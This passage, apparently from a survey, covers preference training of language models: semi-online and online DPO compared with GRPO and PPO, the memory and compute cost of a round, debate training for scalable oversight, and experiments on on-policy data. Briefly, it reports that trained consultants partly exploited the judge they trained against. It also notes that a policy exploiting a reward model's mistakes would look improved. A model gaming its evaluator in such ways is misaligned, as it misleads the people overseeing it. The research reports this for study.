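Ivison and colleagues then replaced PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%, but the overall average rose by only 0.6 points. With prompts from the GSM8K training set, a policy trained with a large reward model reached 62%, up from 46% before preference training. These gains don't depend on PPO itself, and iterative DPO could use the same prompts and the same larger reward model.

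### Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison with GRPO

In early 2024, Guo and colleagues made DPO fully online with a method called online AI feedback. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current policy writes two responses in every training iteration, another language model picks the better one, and the DPO loss updates the policy on that pair, so the refresh interval s is 1. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that requiring pairwise choices limits the use of AI annotators, and that losses designed for fixed datasets are poorly suited to online training. It uses numerical AI rewards instead and reports better results than both online RLHF and the online versions of DPO-type losses.

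Lanchantin and colleagues tested the range between the two extremes. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied s from 1 to infinity, where the starting model writes all the responses. They compared these runs with GRPO on two kinds of task.

The mathematics experiments used 261,440 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, with 1,980 set aside for validation and another 1,980 for testing. A program checked the final answers. DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect response to each problem, both chosen at random. Neither method could learn from problems that the policy always or never solved.

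The chat experiments used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B. DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, while GRPO used the scores directly.

| Training | Math500 (%) | NuminaMath test (%) | AMC23 (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
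| Offline DPO (s = ∞) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO (s = 1) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

GPT-4o judged the responses in both chat columns. On Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, all four methods with regular refreshes scored within 1.7 points of one another and at least 3.5 points above offline DPO. The order within that group means little, because the standard errors are 1.1 to 1.3 points. On AMC23, a small competition test, they are about 5 points. These errors measure only the variation across the 50 solutions sampled for each problem, and repeating the training could shift the results further.

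The gap is much wider in chat, where online DPO beat offline DPO by 23.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. On Arena-Hard, GRPO led online DPO by 3.9 points with GPT-4o as the judge, but online DPO led by 60.1% to 55.0% with an older GPT-4 judge. Online DPO also led on AlpacaEval 2 with the older judge, by 83.1% to 75.2%. The paper's text gives online DPO's relative gain over offline DPO, averaged over both judges, as 56.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.6% on Arena-Hard. Those averages seem to mix the columns of the two benchmarks, and the correct figures are about 57.8% and 44.4%.

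### How well the comparison was matched

Within each task, the methods used the same prompts, reward source, learning rate and batch size. The GRPO runs in the table used eight responses per prompt. Four responses gave a lower Math500 score, 55.7%, and twelve gave 57.6%, so eight was not too few for a fair comparison. The team also left out GRPO's length normalization because it had made training less stable. DPO training could suddenly diverge, and they found that a larger epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimizer, made this less likely. They do not say how much tuning each method received in total.

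In the mathematics runs, offline DPO also kept the starting model as its reference, while semi-online and online DPO replaced the reference model at each refresh. Replacing it loosens the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in iterative DPO with a moving reference, so some of the 5-point gap on Math500 may not come from fresh responses. The chat runs, which show a larger gap, are better evidence for the value of fresh responses because every version of DPO kept the original reference model.

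Offline DPO here means one round of regeneration, so responses from other models don't contribute to the gap. The same reward model labelled the responses in the offline and online chat runs, so knowledge hidden in the labels can't explain the gap either. But the chat runs had only 1,000 prompts. At 32 prompts per step, 1,500 steps make 48 passes over the set, which is unusually heavy reuse and may disadvantage the offline version. The team limited this problem by choosing each run's best checkpoint on a separate set of about 470 prompts.

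The chat scores also warrant caution. After online DPO on WildChat alone, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.8% on AlpacaEval 2, while Meta's own Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 43.5%. The larger model still led on Arena-Hard, 56.4% to 50.4%, and on Math500, 67.2% to 35.0%. The smaller model's Math500 score fell 12.4 points during the chat training. Much of its AlpacaEval gain therefore seems specific to that benchmark. Response length probably contributed despite the length control, since responses grew longer during the online chat runs.

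Training on both tasks at once avoided the loss in mathematics. Online DPO on a mixture of NuminaMath and WildChat prompts reached 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2, about as good as the specialist on each. When the team trained on one task after the other, starting with chat gave 54.7% on Math500 and 71.9% on AlpacaEval 2, while starting with mathematics gave 33.3% and 78.8%. The team ran these combinations only with online DPO, so they don't show whether GRPO handles mixed rewards equally well.

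### Why online DPO and GRPO can behave alike

In the mathematics runs, a short calculation accounts for much of the similarity. Suppose the policy writes N answers to a problem and k of them are right. Lanchantin and colleagues used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1 − k/N and each wrong one −k/N. Ignoring the small KL penalty, the update on this problem follows

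$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i|x)=\frac{k(N-k)}{N}\,\big(\bar g_{\mathrm{right}}-\bar g_{\mathrm{wrong}}\big)$$

where the two terms in brackets are the average gradients of the log probability over the right and the wrong answers.

With online DPO, the reference model equals the policy at each step, because both the generator and the reference are refreshed every time. The margin between the chosen and rejected responses is therefore zero, and the weight in the DPO gradient is exactly one half. For a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, the expected update is

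$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big(\bar g_{\mathrm{right}}-\bar g_{\mathrm{wrong}}\big)$$

DPO and GRPO push the policy in the same direction on each problem but weight the problems differently. With eight answers per problem, GRPO gives a problem with four right answers a weight of 2 and one with a single right answer a weight of 0.875, while DPO weights them equally. DPO's estimate of the direction is also noisier because it uses one pair of answers instead of the whole group.

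Lanchantin and colleagues tried to remove that last difference by averaging the DPO loss over every pair of a right and a wrong answer. Performance hardly changed, and adding the GRPO loss did not change it substantially either. The extra likelihood term that had helped Pang and colleagues so much did not help here, because the chosen responses did not become much less likely without it.

The equivalence is weaker for chat, where DPO uses only the best and worst responses while GRPO uses the scores of all of them. The reference model also stays fixed, so the weight DPO gives each pair changes as the policy moves. The similar chat scores of DPO and GRPO are therefore an empirical result, and could differ with another reward model.

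### How stale the responses may be

With a refresh interval of 100 steps in the mathematics runs, the policy trains on up to 6,400 problems before a newer copy generates the responses. Such intervals permit asynchronous training, in which generation and training run at the same time and the policy learns from responses generated with slightly older weights.

PPO, GRPO and DPO differ in how they treat responses generated by an older version of the policy. PPO corrects for the policy's changes with the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one, and clipping this ratio allows a few updates between refreshes of the generator. The DPO loss has no term for the model that wrote a response, so it needs no such correction, although old pairs may be less informative about the policy's current mistakes. GRPO uses PPO's ratio, but its advantage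 applies to a whole response, while the proof that justifies the ratio in PPO applies to single steps. For that reason, the team refreshed the generator at every step in all its GRPO runs. Semi-online DPO matched GRPO under those conditions, but the experiment did not test how well GRPO works with older responses.

No single value of s is safe for every setup. An interval of 100 steps worked well in mathematics but made chat training too unstable to use. In chat, 100 steps cover the 1,000 prompts about three times, so the policy trains repeatedly on outdated responses. The chat runs also used a lower β (0.01, compared with 0.1 in mathematics), and a lower β lets the policy move further for the same preference labels. How far the policy has moved since the last refresh probably matters more than the number of steps.

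*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied the same question for human annotators, who can hardly label new responses at every training step as a reward model can. It fixed the total number of preference pairs and varied F, the number of times the policy generates responses for labelling. F = 1 is offline DPO on the starting model's responses, and F equal to the number of training steps is fully online training. BPO also uses the model that generated the current pairs as the reference model, whereas the paper's ordinary online DPO keeps the starting model as the reference.

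They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. The scores are win rates against human-written reference texts:

| Task | Offline DPO | BPO, F = 2 | Online DPO, fixed reference | BPO, refreshed at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (%) | 72.0 | 80.2 | 77.2 | 89.5 |
| Helpfulness (%) | 82.2 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 93.5 |

With a single refresh halfway through training (F = 2), BPO beat ordinary online DPO on summaries and came close to it on helpfulness. Comparing BPO runs with each other shows the effect of the refresh interval more clearly, because the rule for choosing the reference model stays the same. In that comparison, one refresh gave 47% of the benefit of refreshing at every step on summaries and 61% on helpfulness. The interval with one refresh was about 300 steps on summaries.

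Changing the reference model also loosens the penalty, which almost disappears in the ideal calculation after hundreds of refreshes. Xu, Li and colleagues tested a related explanation, that BPO does better only because its reference model is better. They gave online DPO a fully trained BPO model as its fixed reference, and BPO still clearly did better. They did not compare BPO with a run that used a fixed reference and a smaller β, which would have tested the effect of the penalty more directly. Changing the reference often also made training unstable, so they trained five LoRA adapters (small sets of additional weights) and merged them afterwards.

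The same reward model labelled the training pairs and determined the win rates, so a policy that exploited its mistakes would appear to improve. The comparison of refresh intervals is otherwise better controlled than most, because each method had the same number of pairs, the same labeller and three runs. However, the experiment did not include PPO, so the results only compare versions of DPO.

### Long reasoning and tasks for agents

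GRPO became popular largely because of its success in training models that reason at length before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1. The near-parity in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments may not extend to such models. They limited mathematics responses to 2,048 tokens and prompted the model for reasoning and a final answer, without a separate thinking stage. The training tasks also involved no tools, web pages or files, which an agent would have to handle over many steps.

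Staleness could do more harm when responses are long. Zhao and colleagues describe how a small change in one token can redirect a long chain of reasoning, so that the policy reaches intermediate states absent from the older responses. The mismatch also grows with length. A KL divergence of 0.001 per token between the current policy and the generator adds up to 0.5 over a 500-token answer and 20 over 20,000 tokens. The same interval of 100 steps might therefore be harmless for short solutions but too long for extended reasoning.

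Developers have a stronger reason to accept some staleness when training agents, because a single attempt at a task can take a long time and the policy would otherwise have to wait for it. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest semi-online training for agents but did not test it. The closest evidence on difficult tasks comes from programming experiments by Xu, Fu and colleagues, in which iterative DPO fell well behind PPO. Length was not the main problem, since the programs had at most 1,024 tokens. The model rarely wrote a correct solution, so many pairs depended on solutions from the dataset. Long reasoning and agent tasks can have the same shortage of successful attempts. Near-parity with GRPO is therefore well supported for short mathematics answers that the model sometimes gets right, but still unproven for longer tasks.

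### The share of the gap recovered

The scores allow a simple estimate of how much a semi-online loop recovers. Offline DPO counts as 0% and a fully online method as 100%:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{semi-online score}-\text{offline score}}{\text{online score}-\text{offline score}}$$

With Lanchantin and colleagues' results, and GPT-4o as the judge for chat, this gives:

| Benchmark | Refresh interval s | Share of the gap to online DPO | Share of the gap to GRPO |
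|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 100 | 104% | 118% |
| Math500 | 10 | 70% | 80% |
| NuminaMath test | 100 | 91% | 121% |
| NuminaMath test | 10 | 94% | 125% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 10 | 93% | 110% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 5 | 82% | 97% |
| Arena-Hard | 10 | 39% | 30% |
| Arena-Hard | 5 | 95% | 72% |

A share above 100% means that the semi-online model scored higher than the online one. The percentages are imprecise. On Math500, the gap between offline and online DPO is only 5 points, with a standard error of about 2 if the errors of the two scores are independent, so the difference between 70% and 104% is not meaningful. The low share on Arena-Hard at s = 10 is less likely to be noise, because the model scored 7.4 points below online DPO and the confidence intervals are about ±2 points. With the older GPT-4 judge, however, the same model recovered 97% of the gap.

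Most of the values are between 70% and just over 100%. They apply to refreshes every 5 to 100 steps, but a typical iterative loop runs much longer between refreshes. Dong and colleagues, for example, update their policy about 310 times per round. The closest controlled result for such an interval is from *BPO*'s summarization experiment, where one refresh after about 300 steps recovered roughly half of what refreshing at every step achieved.

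## What a round costs and what a university group can afford

Iterative DPO performs close to online methods on some tasks, so its value to a small group depends on how much it saves. It needs simpler software, less memory and somewhat less computation than PPO. One round on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about half a day on a single modern GPU. A publishable study costs far more because it needs many such rounds. It also usually relies on models that other organizations have built.

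### What has to fit in memory

Training all of a model's weights with the Adam optimizer takes about 16 bytes per parameter. The weights and their gradients use 2 bytes each, a more precise copy of the weights uses 4, and Adam's two running averages use 8. A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter. If every model has 8 billion parameters, the requirements in gigabytes are:

| Model | PPO | GRPO | DPO | DPO with stored reference probabilities |
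|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, in training | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Value network, in training | 128 | – | – | – |
| Reference model, frozen | 16 | 16 | 16 | – |
| Reward model, frozen | 16 | 16 | – | – |
| Total | 288 | 160 | 144 | 128 |

Storing intermediate results and generating text take additional memory. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also ranks PPO as the most resource-intensive of the online methods it analyses, partly because PPO trains two models. It finds that DPO's demands are close to those of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

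The last column is possible because DPO's responses exist before training starts. The reference model can process every pair once, save two log probabilities per pair, and then be unloaded from memory. For 60,000 pairs, that is 120,000 numbers, which take up less than a megabyte. PPO can't do this because the policy generates its responses during training.

Even 128 GB exceeds the capacity of one 80 GB GPU. A group can split the model over several GPUs, move Adam's averages to the computer's main memory, or train only LoRA adapters. Adapters of rank 128 on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B add about 336 million parameters. The frozen model takes 16 GB, and the adapters, with their gradients and averages, take about 5 GB. If the starting model is also the reference, the group can switch the adapters off to run the reference and doesn't need a second copy of the model.

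A machine with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, enough in principle for PPO at this size. The memory savings therefore matter most to groups that have one or two GPUs or train larger models.

### Three phases on one machine

Iterative DPO generates, scores and trains in turn, so one GPU can load the policy, then the reward model, and then the policy again. The public code repository *online rlhf* uses a script to run these phases in sequence and passes the results between them as files. Its training command reads a file of responses that already have their rewards.

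Separate phases also make generation more efficient. To produce one token, a GPU must read all the model's weights, 16 GB in this case. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most about 210 tokens per second for a single response. If it generates hundreds of responses in parallel, each read of the weights produces hundreds of tokens. When all the prompts are available at the start, the GPU can keep its batches full.

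Fully online training has to generate a small batch of responses before every update, and the update cannot start until the longest response is finished. It must also copy the new weights to the generator after each update. Lanchantin and colleagues ran the trainer as one distributed program and the generator, reference model and reward model as separate services on other GPUs. They copied the policy's weights directly from the training GPUs to the generating GPUs. Over 1,500 updates, the number in their chat runs, fully online training of an 8-billion-parameter model copies 24 terabytes of weights. Copying them every ten updates reduces this to 2.4 terabytes.

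Hu (2024), in an overview of RLHF algorithms, writes that iterative DPO typically takes 3 to 10 rounds with 10,000 to 20,000 samples each, compared with 50 to 100 rounds of sampling for PPO. He considers engineering convenience its main advantage. That advantage has shrunk as software has improved. OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, can place PPO's four models on different GPUs or let them share the same ones, so a small group no longer has to write the code for this itself.

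### The cost of a round with an 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose a round uses 60,000 prompts of 200 tokens each, and the policy generates five responses of 500 tokens to every prompt. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scores the responses, and DPO trains for one pass over the data, with one preference pair per prompt. A common approximation is that a model uses 2 operations per parameter per token to process or generate text, and 6 to train.

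- **Generation:** 60,000 × 5 × 500 = 150 million tokens, at 16 billion operations each, make 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Processing the prompts adds about 8% if the five samples share that work, and the estimate leaves this out.
- **Scoring:** The reward model reads the prompt with every response, which makes 210 million tokens and 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.
- **Training:** The pairs contain 60,000 × 2 × 700 = 84 million tokens. Training takes 4.0 × 10¹⁸ operations and the reference model's pass takes 1.3 × 10¹⁸, or 5.4 × 10¹⁸ in total.

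The time depends on utilization, the share of its peak speed that a GPU achieves. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and the older A100 about 312 trillion. The table assumes 40% utilization for scoring and training but only 10% for generation, because generation spends much of its time reading from memory.

| Phase | Operations | Assumed utilization | H100-hours | A100-hours |
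|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 10% | 6.7 | 21.4 |
| Scoring | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 40% | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| Training and reference pass | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ | 40% | 3.8 | 12.0 |
| Total | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | – | 12.9 | 40.8 |

At an assumed price of $3 per H100-hour, the round costs about $39. Generation accounts for only 22% of the operations but takes about half the time. OpenRLHF's developers put generation at 80% of RLHF training time. It would reach that share here if its utilization fell just below 3%, and the round would then take about 31 H100-hours. Small batches or a few very long responses can lower utilization that far.

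Running more rounds doesn't have to increase the total computation. Three rounds with 20,000 new prompts each take the same computation as one round with 60,000, apart from loading the models. The total triples only if each round reuses all 60,000 prompts.

DPO saves less computation over online methods than the difference in memory suggests. GRPO would need about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations if it trained on all five responses to each prompt, or 1.7 times as many as DPO. PPO with a value network of the same size would need about 3.3 × 10¹⁹, or 2.9 times as many as DPO. Both estimates assume a single pass over the responses.

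### Reported hardware and run times

*Patience Is The Key to Large Language Model Reasoning* (2024) provides a check on the training estimate. One pass of DPO over 10,000 mathematics examples, using adapters on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, took less than five minutes on eight A100s, or under 0.67 GPU-hours. The example above implies 2.0 GPU-hours for 10,000 pairs. Adapters reduce the work by about a quarter because the frozen weights need no gradients. With that reduction, the two figures agree if a problem and its solution average about 330 tokens instead of 700, which is plausible for mathematics exercises.

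*Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a whole loop for a 7-billion-parameter model took about three days on one 80 GB GPU, or 72 GPU-hours. Three rounds of the worked example would take 39 hours on an H100 and 122 on an A100. The settings differ, but the estimate is of the right order of magnitude.

| Work | Training | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
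| Lanchantin and colleagues | DPO and GRPO, 8B | 32 H200s for training, 8 for generation | – |
| SimpleRL, cited by Tu and colleagues | Online reinforcement learning | 32 H100s | 1.5 days |
| PURE, cited by Tu and colleagues | Online reinforcement learning | 8 A100s | – |
| Tu and colleagues | Iterative DPO, 7B | One 80 GB GPU | About 3 days |
| *Patience Is The Key to Large Language Model Reasoning* | One pass of DPO with adapters, 7B | 8 A100s | Under 5 minutes |

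SimpleRL's run comes to 1,152 GPU-hours, 16 times as many as Tu and colleagues' loop, which reached nearly the same average accuracy in mathematics. But projects choose hardware partly for speed, so the ratio overstates the minimum compute needed for online training. Dong and colleagues' recipe uses 128 pairs for each update. Each GPU processes two pairs at a time and accumulates eight steps per update, which implies eight GPUs.

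Several methods known for low cost were first demonstrated in experiments that few universities could repeat. Yuan and colleagues tested self-rewarding on a 70-billion-parameter model, and Pang and colleagues used a model of the same size for their mathematics loop. Full training at that size needs about 1,120 GB of memory, or at least fourteen 80 GB GPUs. The semi-online study used 40 H200 GPUs, and 48 when it combined mathematics and chat. Even 40 of them have more than 5 terabytes of memory, far more than an 8-billion-parameter model requires, so most of the hardware served to shorten the runs. The result should carry over to a smaller machine, but testing as many settings on one would take much longer.

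### Costs outside the loop

Most groups use an existing reward model, as Lanchantin and colleagues did. Dong and colleagues trained their own on about 849,000 preference pairs from ten public datasets. At the average lengths they report, one pass over these pairs takes roughly 28 H100-hours by the arithmetic above, about as much as two rounds of the loop. The labels would have cost far more to produce, but the group did not pay for them. About 68% came from OpenAI's models and the rest came from people.

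Going without a reward model can increase the compute a round takes. A reward model reads each response once, whereas a self-rewarding model has to write an assessment. In Wu and colleagues' meta-rewarding experiment, the model wrote 385,000 assessments of 35,000 responses in each round, before the meta-judge compared any of the assessments.

Commercial models add costs that aren't counted in GPU-hours. Tu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, as a judge and queried it about 7,500 times in each pass over their data. *Patience Is The Key to Large Language Model Reasoning* used GPT-4o to rewrite existing solutions in smaller steps for its training pairs. AlpacaEval 2 requires 805 judgments for every checkpoint a group compares.

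Tuning and repeated runs usually cost more than training the final model. *GPO* (2025), which tests a way to focus training on the critical steps of a solution, reports using about 1,800 GPU-hours on eight H100s and 2 terabytes of storage for checkpoints. The GPU time equals about 140 rounds of the worked example. A smaller study with five settings, three repeats of each and three rounds per run would take about 580 H100-hours, or three days on an eight-GPU machine, and cost about $1,700 at the assumed price. A university group can afford this, but only if it already has a good idea of which settings to try.

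### Training debaters at New York University

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael used the loop to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check. One proposed solution is debate, in which two copies of a model defend different answers and a less informed judge decides between them. The hope is that each side will expose the other's mistakes. The researchers chose DPO over PPO because it was easier to implement and tune.

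The questions were about short stories that only the debaters could read. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the team had fine-tuned on human verdicts, received the speeches and any verified quotations from the story, and gave its confidence in each answer.

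The debater was a Llama-3-8B model with an extended context window, first fine-tuned on debates by people and GPT-4. To create preference pairs, the team had one side write two versions of its speech at each of its two turns. This produced four endings, which the judge assessed. Each speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that side over the endings that followed it. Each debate gave three pairs, one from the opening and two from the second turn. With 1,252 questions and two debates per question, a round yielded 7,512 pairs.

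Ordinary DPO would record only which speech scored higher. Arnesen and colleagues turned the scores r₁ and r₂ into a target probability P and trained the policy to match it:

$$P=\sigma\big(\gamma(r_1-r_2)\big),\qquad L=-P\log P_\theta-(1-P)\log(1-P_\theta)+\alpha L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

Here P_θ is the preference probability that DPO computes from the policy and the reference model, and L_SFT is a supervised loss on the better speech with a small weight, α = 0.005. With γ = 7, confidences of 70% and 50% give a target of 0.80, while 55% and 50% give 0.59, so a narrow win produces a weak preference. With this change, even models trained with two less successful ways of computing the score beat a model trained with ordinary DPO in 71% and 67% of debates.

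The team ran two rounds, restarting each time from the supervised model and training on all the pairs collected so far. Rank-128 adapters saved memory, but the stories run to more than 10,000 tokens, so a pair is about 15 times as long as in the worked example. The same arithmetic gives roughly 16 H100-hours for one pass over the data in each round. The two rounds also needed about 20,000 verdicts from the judge. The team received computing support from New York University's computing centre and API credits from OpenAI.

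The trained model won 67% of its debates against the other checkpoints, compared with 31% for the supervised model. When each model debated a copy of itself, the judge picked the correct answer 4 percentage points more often with the trained model. Arnesen and colleagues give a p-value below 10⁻⁶ for this difference. One verdict on each of the 433 test questions could not produce a p-value that low from a 4-point difference, so the test presumably used more data. The judge had no training on these debaters' speeches, and the debaters' reward did not depend on which answer was correct.

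For comparison, the team trained a consultant, a model that argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. They then tested three ways of presenting its arguments to the judge. The accuracies below are averages over all checkpoints:

| Format | What the judge sees | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Arguments for one answer, which is correct half the time | 68 |
| Ensembled consultancy | Arguments for each answer separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72 |
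| Double consultancy | Arguments for both answers together | 75 |
| Debate | Arguments for both answers, with a chance to reply | 77 |

Training raised the consultant's success rate with the judge from 36% to about 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate in any of the three formats. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much text as the supervised model, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. The debaters' win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with the original judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the debaters learned arguments that work on more than one judge, while the consultants partly exploited the judge they trained with.

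Most of debate's advantage came from showing the judge both sides. Double consultancy came within two points of debate without any replies, and debates with one speech per side were as accurate as those with two. The comparison also favours debate somewhat, because the team trained the consultant only for the single format. Training a model with both sets of arguments in front of the judge might have improved accuracy too. The debaters had access to a story that the judge didn't, so the result may not extend to judges who can see all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

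## Experiments that isolate the effect of on-policy sampling

Two studies removed most of the confounds in the comparisons above, such as a better labeller, more prompts or a moving reference model. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) tested five explanations for the advantage of online training. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) varied the freshness of the responses and the type of loss separately to find when each matters.

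### An 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a measure of quality they could use as often as they liked, so they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons and treated its preference labels as ground truth. This "golden" model relabelled the original response pairs, and both the offline and online runs started from the relabelled dataset. The offline run trained the policy directly on these pairs. For the online run, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the smaller model labelled the better one, and the policy trained on the new pairs before generating the next batch.

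The policy and the smaller preference model had 770 million parameters each. Both runs began from the same fine-tuned model and used the same loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right]-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The IPO loss is lowest when the difference between the log ratios is 1/(2β), which is 5 for the team's usual β of 0.1, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

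Tang and colleagues compared the runs at equal KL divergence from the starting model. A policy's win rate tends to rise as it moves away from that model and fall once it over-optimizes, so comparing the runs after equal numbers of steps might measure one near its peak and the other past it. To calculate the win rate, they used the golden model to compare each policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts.

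Online training generally performed better than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its peak performance was higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data than on Anthropic's harmlessness data and Chatbot Arena. Tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because the offline results pool runs with several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online runs all used one setting. That setting came partly from earlier tuning on the summaries.

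The result is surprising because the online policy receives no new information about the golden model's preferences. In most reinforcement learning, an agent that tries something new gets a true reward for it, but here a preference model trained on the offline pairs only predicts the reward. The offline run even has more accurate labels, since they come directly from the golden model.

### Replaying the online run's own data

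One explanation is coverage, meaning that an online policy changes as it trains and so produces a wider variety of responses over a whole run than a fixed dataset contains. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000 in 4,000 batches, and trained a new policy on them. Replaying the batches in their original order reproduced the online run, apart from small numerical differences between computations on the same hardware.

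A policy trained on a shuffled copy of the online run's preference pairs sees the same prompts, responses and labels as the online policy, but in a different order. It did little better than ordinary offline training. Data coverage alone therefore can't explain the gap between online and offline training, and neither can the labels, because the same preference model supplied them in both runs.

Shuffling breaks the match between each response and the policy that trains on it. Early in training, the policy trains on responses from late checkpoints that it would hardly ever generate, and near the end it trains on mistakes it no longer makes. But shuffling also removes the gradual progression from weak responses to strong ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that progression from the effect of training on the current policy's own responses.

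The training data does not have to match the current policy exactly. Slight shuffling left performance level, and only heavier shuffling lowered it. This agrees with the later finding that semi-online DPO works about as well as fully online DPO when the generator is a few steps behind. On Chatbot Arena, even full shuffling came close to online training, so the order of the data seems to matter less there. The replayed data is useful only as a diagnostic, since collecting it requires running the online method first.

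### Strong responses that the policy would not write

To test whether poor responses were limiting offline training, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy, which had a high win rate, write both responses to every prompt in the original dataset. The golden model labelled these pairs. Offline training on them improved the starting model only slightly, even after 20,000 steps.

Existing theory predicts a much larger improvement. If μ is the policy that wrote the data, the exact solution of the IPO problem is

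$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y\succ\mu\,|\,x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where p(y ≻ μ | x) is the probability that y beats a response from μ. With β = 0.1, a response that always beats the dataset's answers gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over one that always loses to them. The derivation assumes that μ gives every possible response some of the time. In practice the strong policy wrote a narrow range of good answers, and the pairs ranked these against each other. They contained almost none of the mediocre answers that the starting model usually gave, so the loss had no direct way to make those less likely.

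Tang and colleagues then built datasets from the starting model and from checkpoints of the online run, again with golden labels. Pairs with one response from step 800 and one from step 4,000 worked poorly, even though they contrast a weaker answer with a stronger one. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from step 800 worked much better, about as well as the original dataset, though which of the two was ahead varied by task. The original responses were also close to the starting model, because the team had fine-tuned it on both sides of every pair. Offline training benefited most when at least one response in each pair resembled the starting model's output, which supports one-round regeneration.

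### Better classifiers, worse writers

DPO and IPO train the policy to tell chosen responses from rejected ones by the difference in their log ratios. Offline policies might do badly because they are poor classifiers. Preference models of the same size were 70–90% accurate on the training pairs, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. The preference model also remained more accurate on responses generated during an online run, although its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data.

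A policy's own accuracy, however, did not predict how well it wrote. Offline policies classified 60–70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies classified just under 50% correctly but still wrote better answers. The online policy's training pairs keep changing, so it never has to fit one fixed set. No policy ranked its own samples reliably better than chance.

These figures don't rule out that the preference model helps by being a better teacher than the offline loss. The replay test is more informative on this point, because the shuffled run used labels from the same teacher and still fell behind.

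The log probabilities of the original chosen responses fell in every run, and they fell most in offline training. Such preference displacement can make a policy a better classifier without improving its own answers, which may explain how an offline policy can classify well but write poorly. Only online training corrects the policy's own answers with new labels.

### The loss and the size of the policy

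Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a best-of-two method, which trains the policy by supervised learning on only the better response of each pair. Online training still outperformed offline training on two of the three datasets. On the third, Chatbot Arena, offline training matched it and was slightly ahead at high KL divergence.

With best-of-two, the shuffled replay also matched online training over the range of KL divergence the runs reached, so coverage explains the gap fairly well for this loss. The result plausibly differs from IPO's because a good answer is still worth imitating later in training, while lowering the probability of an answer the policy no longer produces does little to correct its current mistakes.

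In the last test, the team trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters, keeping the same small preference model. For each size, they took the 90th percentile of all runs as the best achievable result. On two of three tasks, the shuffled replay came much closer to online training as the policy grew. The gap for ordinary offline training also narrowed, but more slowly. The pattern on Chatbot Arena was unclear.

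The exact order of the data may therefore matter less for large models than the main experiment suggests. But the larger policies were trained for fewer steps and on smaller batches to save computation. If they moved less far from the starting model as a result, the shuffled responses were less stale for them. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of model size.

### Freshness and negative gradients in simpler tasks

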